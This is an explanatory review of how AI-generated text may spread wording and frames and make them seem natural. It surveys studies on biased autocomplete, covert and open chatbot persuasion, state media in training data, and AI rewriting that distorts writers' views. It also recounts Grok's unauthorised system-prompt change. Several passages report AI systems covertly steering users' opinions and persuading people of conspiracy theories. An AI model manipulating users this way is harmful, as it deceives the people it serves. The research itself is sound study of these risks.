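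The content in Brazil, India and Rwanda also differs from that of the magazines Barthes wrote about, which repeated what their readers' society already took for granted. The Brazilian novelas showed small families to people who mostly knew large ones, and *New Dawn* showed people defying their leaders in Rwanda, where there are proverbs about the value of keeping quiet. If large families had seemed natural in Brazil, television helped to make them seem optional. These studies are therefore better evidence that repeated content can undo naturalisation than that it can produce it.

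Demographers have come closer to measuring what people take for granted. When interviewers in poorer countries ask women how many children they would ideally have, some say they don't know or it is up to God. In 1973 Ansley Coale argued that birth rates can fall lastingly only once couples see the number of children they have as a choice. In 2017 Margaret Frye and Lauren Bachan examined 19 years of surveys from 32 countries and found that answers without a number decline most in the early stages of a fall in birth rates. Education and knowledge of contraception were the most consistent predictors of whether a woman gave a number.

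A woman who gives no number when asked about family size may be in something like what Bourdieu called doxa, where the question doesn't occur to her. She may also be religious, or unwilling to discuss it with a stranger. But if such answers became rarer soon after a television signal reached an area, and not before, that would be fairly good evidence that television had led women to see family size as a choice.

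By 2000, Brazilian women were having an average of 2.3 children. To find out whether small families have come to seem natural there, researchers would need to ask people a different question, such as how much a couple would have to explain having six children, compared with having two.

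## What changes when the repeating voice is an AI system?

Everyone who watched a Globo novela saw the same episode and knew which network had made it, whereas a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, writes a different answer for each user. Users often present these answers under their own names. The model generates text using statistical patterns learned from enormous collections of text, most of it written by people. Its answers therefore rework what people have already written, but they may also change what people write next.

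### From a model's answer to common usage

*Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) describes how wording from an AI system could become standard in a community. Suppose a charity worker asks a model to draft a grant application, and the draft describes homelessness as a shortage of housing rather than a result of addiction or bad luck (generation). She decides whether the draft suits her purpose and her funders (selection), then sends it off with the wording intact (uptake). Her charity copies the passage into a template for later applications (persistence). Finally, the wording returns to shared language, as colleagues and funders read it and may write that way themselves. If the charity publishes its applications online, a company may also train its next model on them.

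The return to human readers matters most in this account, because it would work even if nobody ever trained another model. The paper is conceptual, and it uses existing studies to illustrate the pathway, not to prove that all of it happens. It makes five claims:

- Generating text changes nothing by itself. A model affects common usage only if people take up its text and keep it in circulation.
- Uptake can preserve usage as well as change it. If most charities already blamed a housing shortage, AI drafts that did the same would leave the balance where it was, but part of the repetition would now come from a machine.
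- Some people's uptake has far more effect than others'. A funder who puts a phrase in its application form influences every applicant. Developers have influence earlier on, because users can't choose a phrase that the model never offers.
- People who use the same model tend to move in the same direction, without coordinating or even knowing about each other.
- Small effects can add up if the same wording keeps arriving and stays in use.

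The second claim creates a problem for researchers. If AI text mostly repeats what a field already says, comparing the field before and after will show no change. Gerbner's theory of television had a similar difficulty.

### An illustration of slow drift

Some made-up numbers illustrate the fifth claim. Suppose a field's publications use a frame 30% of the time, while a model uses it 80% of the time. In each period, 5% of new text comes from the model, and the other 95% repeats the previous period's mix of frames. After one period, the frame's share is 0.95 × 30% + 0.05 × 80% = 32.5%. The gap between the field and the model shrinks by a twentieth each period, so after n periods the share is (80 − 50 × 0.95ⁿ)%. It reaches about 50% after 10 periods and 62% after 20, although it never rises by more than 2.5 percentage points in one period.

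Small changes in what people do with the model's text make a large difference:

| What happens to the model's text | After 10 periods | After 20 periods | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept it and build on it | 50% | 62% | 80% |
| Editors remove the frame from half of the passages that use it | 34% | 36% | 40% |
| Half of it comes from a second model that uses the frame 10% of the time | 36% | 40% | 45% |
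| People read it once and never reuse it | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% |

A second model helps only if it frames the matter differently. By the same arithmetic, a model that rarely used the frame would gradually make it less common.

The weakest assumption is that the other 95% of writers repeat the previous period. Real writers know their subject from experience and respond to events and critics. If they kept moving back towards their old habits, the drift would stop well short of 80%. The calculation also assumes the model stays fixed, but companies keep replacing their models. Even if a frame appears in 62% of a field's texts, the writers who use it may still know of others.

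### When common wording becomes a norm

Liapis and Panagopoulos distinguish a regularity, a pattern people often use, from a norm, a pattern people treat as correct. They suggest three markers of a norm: people correct departures from it, they expect it of one another and want an explanation when it is absent, and institutions write it into templates, style guides or marking schemes.

Their example is a school where teachers borrow a model's phrases for feedback on essays. The phrases spread from class to class and end up in the marking scheme, and a student who writes differently may then lose marks. This can happen without anyone in the school knowing that the phrases came from a machine. The marker about expectation closely resembles one sign of naturalisation, the higher standard for change. But a norm is not always naturalised, since a marking scheme can also enforce wording that everyone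 in the school knows is arbitrary.

### What television and advertising could not do

When many people write with the same language model, readers encounter one source through what look like separate voices. If a thousand charities use one model to write their grant applications, a funder may read the same frame a thousand times and conclude that the whole field agrees. A broadcaster also reaches millions of people from one source, but viewers can tell that they are all hearing the same voice.

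A model can also express one assumption in many different sentences, each fitted to the user's request. People sometimes react against a statement once they notice somebody repeating it, but varied wording makes the repetition much harder to notice.

The model also acts as a helper, so the user has asked for the text and usually has no reason to suspect a sales pitch. An advertisement has to compete with thoughts people already have, but a model's draft arrives while the user is still working out what to say and can supply the words for an unfinished thought. Liapis and Panagopoulos describe a scientist with a half-formed idea who reads several AI-written versions until one "clicks". The scientist then goes on thinking about the idea in those words.

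When the scientist publishes the sentence, readers judge it by how much they trust the scientist. Liapis and Panagopoulos call this "provenance laundering". Readers may be as careful as ever about who is speaking, but they are checking the wrong source. A label such as "written with AI" solves only part of the problem, because it applies to one document and the phrase can spread to others.

None of these elements is wholly new. Ayer knew what it wanted readers to take for granted, and it supplied newspapers with items about film stars' diamonds, so readers met an advertiser's idea in a journalist's voice. Schools and dictionaries standardised language long before computers did. Liapis and Panagopoulos accept this, but they argue that the combination is new, as is the lack of any identifiable person who sets the standard.

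### How much text already involves AI

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million web pages in many languages, collected between 2019 and August 2026. AI detectors make more mistakes on some kinds of page than others, so the researchers estimated the error rates and corrected for them. By August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

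The increase came mostly from small businesses, local organisations and personal sites that few important sites link to. On this least connected part of the web, 27.5% of pages contained AI text, compared with 11.6% on the most central sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. People probably spend more time on well-connected sites, so the share of AI text in what they read may be below 24%. But companies may still train models on pages that hardly anyone reads, so those pages can influence later models.

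AI use is much more common in scientific writing. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) analyzes nearly 1.2 million open-access papers and estimates that by December 2025, AI had helped write or edit at least part of 89% of them.

They estimated this from 379 words that became unusually frequent after ChatGPT appeared. For example, the trend up to 2022 led them to expect "these" in 33% of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. The extra 17 percentage points must come from the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word, which implies that AI was used in at least 17 ÷ 67, or 25%, of all abstracts. Checking many words at once catches papers that any single word would miss, so it gives a higher and more accurate estimate.

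In passages of equal length, the estimate was 68% for the Discussion section, where scientists interpret their results, and 32% for the Methods. AI is therefore most involved in the part of a paper where framing matters most, though it may often have only corrected the grammar. The estimate for all of 2025 was 85% for papers from South Korea and 28% for papers from the UK, which suggests that many authors use AI for help with English.

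The method assumes that scientists writing without AI would have kept to the earlier trend. If they have picked up the new words from reading AI text, the method wrongly counts them as AI users. Holzwarth and colleagues think this effect is small, and point to a publisher's survey in which over 70% of researchers said they used AI for writing.

### From the page to speech

Speech is a better test than writing of whether people have adopted a model's words, because a word in a document may have come straight from the model. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found early signs of a change in word use in talks at machine learning conferences, but speakers often prepare talks in writing.

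In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied unscripted podcasts, and they have since extended the study to April 2026. They analysed 737,083 hours of conversation. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they combined usage data for other words that ChatGPT does not favour and that had followed a similar trend before its release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than estimated (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The increase was around 30% in education and business podcasts, and there was no increase in sports podcasts.

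Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, and by the end of the study it was 15% below the predicted level in science and technology podcasts. By then the word had become notorious as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models had largely stopped using it. Other words that ChatGPT used heavily, such as "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common than predicted. People seem to have cut back on the word they recognised as a sign of AI but kept using some of the others.

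An experiment with 496 people tested whether talking to a chatbot is enough to cause such a change. Each person played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 people noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

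This is good evidence that people can adopt a machine's wording without noticing, at least for a few minutes. But people pick up words from each other to a similar degree, and these words carry little ideology. "Mug" and "cup" mean nearly the same thing, and using "delve" or "meticulous" doesn't commit anyone to a view of the world.

### Words are the lowest rung

Liapis and Panagopoulos arrange the possible effects of AI text on a ladder. The higher effects would matter more, but researchers have less evidence for them.

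| Level | Evidence so far, in their assessment | What would count against their theory |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Substantial, for academic, institutional and spoken English | Word use changes just as much where few people use AI |
| Stock phrases and the structure of documents | Emerging | People's writing becomes more alike only while they are using AI |
| Frames and arguments | Experiments that last a single session | The effects fade afterwards and don't reappear in unassisted writing |
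| Concepts and the distinctions people draw | None yet | Concepts stay the same despite heavy uptake of AI wording |

They also know of no systematic evidence that AI wording has acquired any of their three markers of a norm. Naturalisation belongs near the top of the ladder, so the high figures for AI-assisted text are little direct evidence of it, though they do show that AI wording has a wide channel through which to spread.

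There is some reason to expect AI systems to affect people's perspectives and reasoning as well as their wording. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) review evidence that models make language more uniform. A model learns to predict likely continuations, which favours common phrasings over rare ones, and training it on people's ratings of its answers tends to reduce variety further. AI-written college application essays, for example, vary less than students' essays and read more like those of well-off applicants. They argue that perspectives and styles of reasoning may narrow in the same way, towards those of wealthy English-speaking countries.

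Other researchers use the term "machine culture" for the wider process in which machines help to create, pass on and select parts of human culture. If people then supply the text for later models, any narrowing could compound. In experiments, models trained carelessly on other models' output lost rare patterns, a problem known as model collapse, but keeping the original human text in the training data can prevent this. Yakura and colleagues add that human language is no longer entirely independent of the models, because people have begun to talk a little like them.

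### Deliberate steering and unplanned defaults

A model can favour a frame because somebody told it to, or because the frame was common in its training data. The second case is called default framing, where the model uses a frame without anybody asking for it.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, provided a crude example of steering in May 2025. For several hours on 14 May, it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim, in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports that one question came from a baseball podcast asking about a player's statistics. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported xAI's explanation that an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot, had "directed Grok to provide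 a specific response on a political topic". The change had bypassed the company's review process, and xAI promised new checks and published Grok's system prompts. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February.

The episode shows how easily one person can change what a chatbot tells a very large number of users. It was a hopeless way to make an idea seem natural, because the answers were so out of place that people noticed within hours. A slight change that affected only answers to relevant questions would have been much harder to detect.

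Default framing has no such moment of discovery. The best evidence on where it comes from is *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which combines six studies. The researchers searched a large public collection of training text for passages that matched about 730,000 Chinese news articles scripted or selected by the state. They found matches in 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of this text had been separated from its source before any model learned from it.

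To test whether training text changes a model's answers, researchers gave a small open model further training on different kinds of Chinese text. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics had a weaker effect. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a version trained on many more than 6,400 scripted articles called China a democracy.

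Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what commercial models learn from, so the evidence about those models is indirect. Raters compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, but only about half the time when the questions weren't about China. Across 37 countries, each with a largely separate language, models also gave more pro-government answers in the local language where the press was less free. Messing (2026), one of the researchers, repeated the comparison with current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers.

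People who write in Chinese may also view China more favourably for reasons unrelated to state media, so the language comparisons alone can't establish the cause. The comparisons are persuasive mainly because the training experiment shows that scripted text has the predicted effect. State media's influence may be greater in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) estimates that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

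So steering is hard to separate from defaults. Chinese officials deliberately scripted the articles, presumably for Chinese readers, and American companies then unintentionally passed on some of the articles' slant. Developers can also intervene, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data, reasoning that Russian law suppresses the opposing views. That seems defensible, but it is also a decision about framing that few users will hear about.

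### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act bans manipulation by AI in Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since 2 February 2025. The wording, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, sets several conditions, and a system must meet all of them to fall under the ban:

- It uses subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
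- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- This causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to somebody.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the ban on manipulative AI can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate, so an unplanned default is not automatically exempt. But slow framing is unlikely to meet the ban's other conditions. For example, a wedding-planning assistant that always assumes the couple will buy a diamond ring states nothing false, and many of its users would have bought one anyway. A couple who bought one only because of the assistant could hardly prove it, and the cost of a ring may not count as significant harm.

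Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the Commission's guidelines also call for a plausible causal link between the technique and the distorted behaviour. When a frame spreads through thousands of conversations, templates and other people's remarks, nobody can identify a single link. The guidelines are not binding, and regulators must assess each case separately (Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*), so a court might take a broader view. Still, the article's conditions fit a system that tricks someone into a harmful decision much better than one that gradually changes what a population takes for granted.

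### Could models widen the range of frames?

Unlike a magazine advertisement, a model can suggest twenty ways to mark an engagement without a diamond ring, within seconds of being asked. It can also give the ring's history or the best case against it. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that models can simulate a broader range of perspectives than any one individual has. For someone who gets most of their news from one paper and a few like-minded friends, a model may well be the most varied source available.

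AI can also let more people take part in a debate. Liapis and Panagopoulos describe models as a possible "technology of access" for people who have never mastered the official language of complaints and applications. With AI's help, scientists who write poor English can get a fairer hearing for ideas that English speakers might otherwise never read. But their ideas may end up expressed in standard phrases.

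Models also differ in their defaults. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* reports that models from different regions judge political figures differently, so people who consult several could encounter different framings. In speech, Yakura and colleagues found that words ChatGPT favours became more common, but they found no matching decline in the words it avoids, so people seem so far to have added to their vocabulary without discarding much.

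However, each person can see a variety of ideas while people across the population see much the same ones. If all couples ask the same model for twenty ways to mark an engagement, each couple may see more options than before, but they may all see roughly the same twenty. Sourati and colleagues note that models' answers may still be less varied than real groups of people.

Users may also not think to ask an AI system for alternatives. Someone who already suspects that an engagement ring is optional can easily get a model to list alternatives, but a couple who take the ring for granted will ask which one to buy. Whether AI widens or narrows what the couple considers then depends on the model's default answer, especially whether it mentions that some couples do without a ring.

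## What have experiments with AI systems found?

In experiments with AI systems, chatbots that argue openly have the largest effects, which is some evidence against the idea that influence works best when it bypasses evaluation. But people who write with a biased AI assistant also change their opinions, and most of them don't notice.

### Writing with a biased autocomplete

In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that was biased for or against social media and suggested how to continue their sentences. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that these people were twice as likely as people writing unaided to produce a paragraph that agreed with the assistant. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

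Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in Science Advances in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. One group wrote alone. Another saw suggestions from a model that the researchers had set up to favour testing. Each suggestion was about 24 words long, and people could accept it by pressing tab. Everyone then gave their opinion of testing and of unrelated topics, which were included to disguise the study's purpose. On a five-point scale, the people who saw suggestions were almost half a point more favourable to testing than those who wrote alone.

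A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before they started writing, and their opinions shifted less, so the information in the suggestions can't explain the whole effect. About 30% of the people with the assistant never accepted a suggestion, but their opinions shifted too.

In the second experiment, with 1,097 people, the researchers measured opinions weeks beforehand to see how far each person's views moved. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example in which a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The views of people who wrote with the assistant again moved towards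 its side, while the views of those who wrote without it did not change.

Roughly three-quarters of the people who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced them. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others right afterwards. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that neither reduced the shift.

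Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations and says that the experiments could not separate them. People may adjust their stated opinion to match what they have just written, they may infer their opinion from what they wrote, or the assistant's arguments may still be fresh in their minds. The first two would help explain why warnings failed, because a warning gives people a reason to distrust the assistant, but by the end they are relying on an essay that feels like their own.

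Nobody knows whether the shift lasts, because the researchers measured opinions soon after people wrote the essay. Opinions reported minutes after writing an essay are also weak evidence of how people will vote, even if, as Naaman told Science News, 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election.

### Judging only what the assistant suggests

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what happens while people write with a one-sided assistant. They interviewed 19 people who had just used one to write about social media, replaying each person's session and asking what they had been thinking at particular moments. They also analysed records of 1,291 sessions from Jakesch's 2023 experiment.

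Suggestions appeared whenever someone paused for a second or two, which is often when a writer is working out what to say next. People then stopped writing to read them. They mostly accepted suggestions that they agreed with or that at least didn't contradict their views. One participant (P15) had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Others reworded the suggestions they had accepted or added examples from their own lives, but usually kept the original point. Some people who disliked a suggestion wrote a reply to it, so it still determined what they wrote about.

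The people interviewed felt in control throughout because they could reject or edit anything. But they could not choose which ideas the assistant showed them.

In the larger set of records, seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the topic would appear in the essay by 3.97. For example, if 20% of essays would otherwise have mentioned loneliness, about 50% would mention it after a suggestion. For the words that people typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high, which would raise the 20% to about 29%.

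These figures probably exaggerate the assistant's influence. Autocomplete continues what the writer has begun, so someone who starts a sentence about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between groups is more reliable, because people were randomly assigned an assistant. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while people with the positive one wrote more about keeping in touch and connecting with people around the world. Both groups covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone.

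This is the clearest case in the AI experiments of people judging content against too few alternatives. Judging a claim at first reading protects people from the illusory truth effect for a while. These writers judged every suggestion as it appeared, but that didn't protect them, because each suggestion was reasonable by itself and the bias was in which suggestions the assistant offered. Bhat and colleagues point out that their assistant had a strong, deliberate slant. An ordinary one might narrow what people write about without changing their opinions.

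### Eight weeks of covert argument

These writers all wrote about topics the researchers had chosen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how a slanted chatbot affects people who use it for their own purposes. They built a service much like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

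The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was told to do this only when the conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or money. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, each person in one of these two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

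Basic income should have been a favourable topic, because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it is easy to bring up in a conversation about work.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

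The covert effect was barely statistically significant, and the one-point change in support could easily be due to chance. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment showed no clear sign that the effect was growing.

Compared with the group that used the unmodified chatbot, the covert group rated its chatbot as more biased (by 0.12 SD) and was less inclined to keep using it (by 0.11 SD). The persuasion attempt therefore changed these participants' opinion of the chatbot more than their opinion of basic income.

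### Weak influence, or too small a dose?

Only 60% of the covert group ever had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income. After five weeks only a third had had one, so the researchers gave all the groups a daily economics story and suggested topics to get more people talking about money. Even then, the chatbot raised basic income in just 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. People whose chatbot argued for the policy had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, and people whose chatbot argued against it had 1.8. The sentences that named basic income came to about 54 words per conversation in the covert group, compared with 212 in the open group.

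Velez and colleagues make a good case that covert persuasion is weak in ordinary use. They worked hard to create openings for persuasion that a real company would lack. Political conversations with chatbots are also rare. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, were about elections and voting.

The covert conversations' small effect isn't fully explained by how rarely the intended argument came up. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the argument by 51 percentage points. If the argument affected only people who heard it, its effect on them was the group's average effect of 0.034 SD divided by 0.51, or about 0.07 SD, which is only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A company could instruct its chatbot to argue harder or more often, but more users would notice.

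The study provides much less evidence about repetition, however. Two or three brief mentions in eight weeks is far fewer than the 27 showings that some participants in Hassan and Barber's experiment saw in an hour. Velez and colleagues did compare people by how many openings their earlier conversations would have given the chatbot. The third of participants with the most openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, and the extra exposure made no detectable difference to their attitudes. But the groups differed by only about one conversation, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a noticeably larger effect in people with more openings.

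The effect may also have worn off between mentions. It was 0.099 SD among people who had an opening for the argument in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 SD among everyone who had one in the seven days before it. People's own behaviour determined who was in these groups, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the effect does fade within days, daily mentions might add up, but a few scattered over two months would not.

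A side experiment on the same platform, run before the main one, produced a much larger effect. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. They gave it a similar instruction to present social media favourably to some participants, and it gave the rest a balanced account. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 SD, of which 0.101 SD remained three weeks later.

This is closer to default framing than the basic-income test was, because a chatbot with a default frame doesn't need to introduce a subject the user has already asked about. The autocomplete experiments are also close to default framing, since everyone in them was writing about the issue. Their shift of almost half a point is close to the 0.49 points in the open conversation, although the issues and questions were different.

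Both readings seem right, but they concern different situations. A company that quietly told its chatbot to promote an unrelated policy would probably achieve little and annoy some of its users. But the study involved only rare interruptions over eight weeks, so it could not test whether a frame gains influence when it recurs in hundreds of answers to people's own questions.

### When the AI argues openly

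Open argument seems to persuade people mostly by giving them reasons. Earlier work had shown that a conversation with an AI system could substantially weaken people's belief in a conspiracy theory. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested why in two experiments with 2,193 Americans who held such beliefs, removing one possible cause at a time.

The effect persisted when people were told in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, when the conversation was presented as a debate, and when a single tailored message replaced the conversation. It shrank substantially only when the AI had to persuade people without evidence or arguments. This suggests that people critically evaluated what the AI told them.

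Weighing reasons doesn't help much if the reasons are false. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 2,724 Americans talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, and the AI argued either for or against it. In the first of three experiments, which used a version without safety restrictions, belief fell by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 13.7 when it argued in favour. The standard version had similar effects.

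People also thought that the AI promoting the theory had better arguments. They evaluated the arguments but apparently didn't check the supposed facts in them, so this belongs with content that is stated but not checked. A second conversation that corrected the false claims easily undid the effect, leaving people believing the theory less than they had at the start. Telling the AI to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories.

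The same reliance on information appears in political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Models became up to 51% more persuasive when trained to persuade and up to 27% more persuasive when given different instructions. Both methods worked by getting the model to use more information, and both had a larger effect than tailoring messages to individuals.

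Evidence is mixed on whether warnings protect people from persuasion in conversations with AI. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI aimed to persuade them made no difference, but Velez and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 in which people were better protected. Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison found that models are less persuasive when people think the models are politically biased, and Reed Orchinik and David Rand found that a short lesson about AI helps protect people. Perhaps a persuasive aim doesn't bother people much if the arguments look fair, whereas bias gives them a reason to discount the arguments.

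### One claim in many wordings

In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether repetition works better when AI rewords the claim each time. They took text that had been posted repeatedly in two American disinformation campaigns, one about the 2020 election and one about Covid-19. ChatGPT then wrote paraphrases that kept the meaning but used a more varied vocabulary.

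In the experiment, 1,200 Americans read sets of ten posts. For two of the three groups, seven of the ten posts repeated a campaign's message, either word for word or in paraphrase. The third group read other posts.

Neither exact copies nor paraphrases significantly raised belief overall. Paraphrases slightly raised people's estimates of how many others accepted the campaign's story, and exact copies did not do so reliably. But the difference between the two was not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that paraphrasing works better. An unplanned analysis found that paraphrases raised belief in the exact claim more among Republicans than among Democrats. Exact copies made people less willing to share the posts, while paraphrases had no clear effect on sharing.

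Varying the wording did not hide the campaign in this experiment. People rated how strongly the posts seemed intended to persuade at 5.14 out of 6 for copies and 5.20 for paraphrases. Seven out of ten posts made the same point, which is hard to miss however it is worded, but people might not notice a subtler campaign.

This experiment was a reasonable test of a short, heavy campaign but a poor test of familiarity. Most participants already rejected the claims, rating them about 2.5 out of 6. They also rated only repeated claims, with no new ones for comparison, and the illusory truth effect often disappears in that design. The effect on perceived agreement resembles Paluck's finding in Rwanda that views of what is normal shifted more easily than beliefs, but it was one small effect among many comparisons.

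An experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* used far more repetition. On each of 300 trials, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer and could change their own. They changed it on about a third of the trials where the AI disagreed with them. Interacting with the system also made people's own judgements more biased.

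The result is striking for such a simple judgement, but it may not show that familiarity bypasses evaluation. The researchers had told people that the AI was trained for the task, and anyone who believed that had a good reason to learn from its answers.

### Opinions that change in the rewriting

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI rewriting changes readers' impressions of a writer. In the main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs with their opinions on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's paragraph, bullet points or numerical rating, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their opinion.

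Writers edited only 23% of the AI versions and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. About 10,000 other people then rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, and raters found the text 23.4 points more informative. The AI versions also made writers seem richer and better educated.

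Most writers said they did not want AI to make them look more extreme. But when the researchers warned a new group that AI tends to do this, people edited no more often and liked the AI versions just as much. They seem to accept the distortion because they like the rest of the text.

Röttger and colleagues also tested ways to reduce the distortion. Among 769 new writers, the standard versions of the assistant made people seem 7.4 points more extreme. Instructing the assistant to preserve the writer's position lowered this to 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then trained two separate models on the readers' ratings to predict how readers would perceive a text. The assistant wrote several drafts, and the researchers used these models to select the one whose position should seem closest to the writer's own. This cut the distortion to 3.4 points, a reduction of 54.6%,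 without changing the assistant itself.

It also reduced the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI version from 58.9% to 48.8%, probably because the selected drafts sounded less clear and confident. Developers would therefore have to give up some of what their customers like in order to represent them accurately.

In a further study of 7,996 people, the AI-rewritten paragraphs also moved readers' opinions on the issues 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did. The difference was 2.9 points where the AI had changed readers' impressions most, and there was none where it had changed them little.

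This partly fits the route in which content is never stated. No sentence in the paragraph claims that its writer is confident or well educated, so readers have nothing to dispute. But the measure of distortion included how informative and clear the text seemed, so readers may have been responding sensibly to better arguments, even if the person credited with them hadn't thought of them.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI rewriting pushes opinions in a particular direction. This project is separate from the previous one, though researchers from Oxford and the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam worked on both. The team had nine models write or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the original voice and meaning. Software then scored how strongly each post favoured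 one side.

The models still shifted the posts, mostly in the same directions. According to the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026), their edits favoured gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and went against atheism and the death penalty. Asking a model for its opinion isn't a reliable way to find such a slant, because the models gave positive answers about atheism but tended to edit posts against it.

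To see how such edits could spread, Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model in which each person's opinion is a weighted average of their starting opinion and the opinions they see from others after the AI has edited them. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose everyone starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 0.8. One edit turns 0.5 into 0.53. If people give their starting opinion a weight of 20%, the group eventually settles at about 0.59, almost three times as far from 0.5 as one edit would move it. If they give it a weight of 50%, the group settles at about 0.53, so the effect of the edit isn't amplified.

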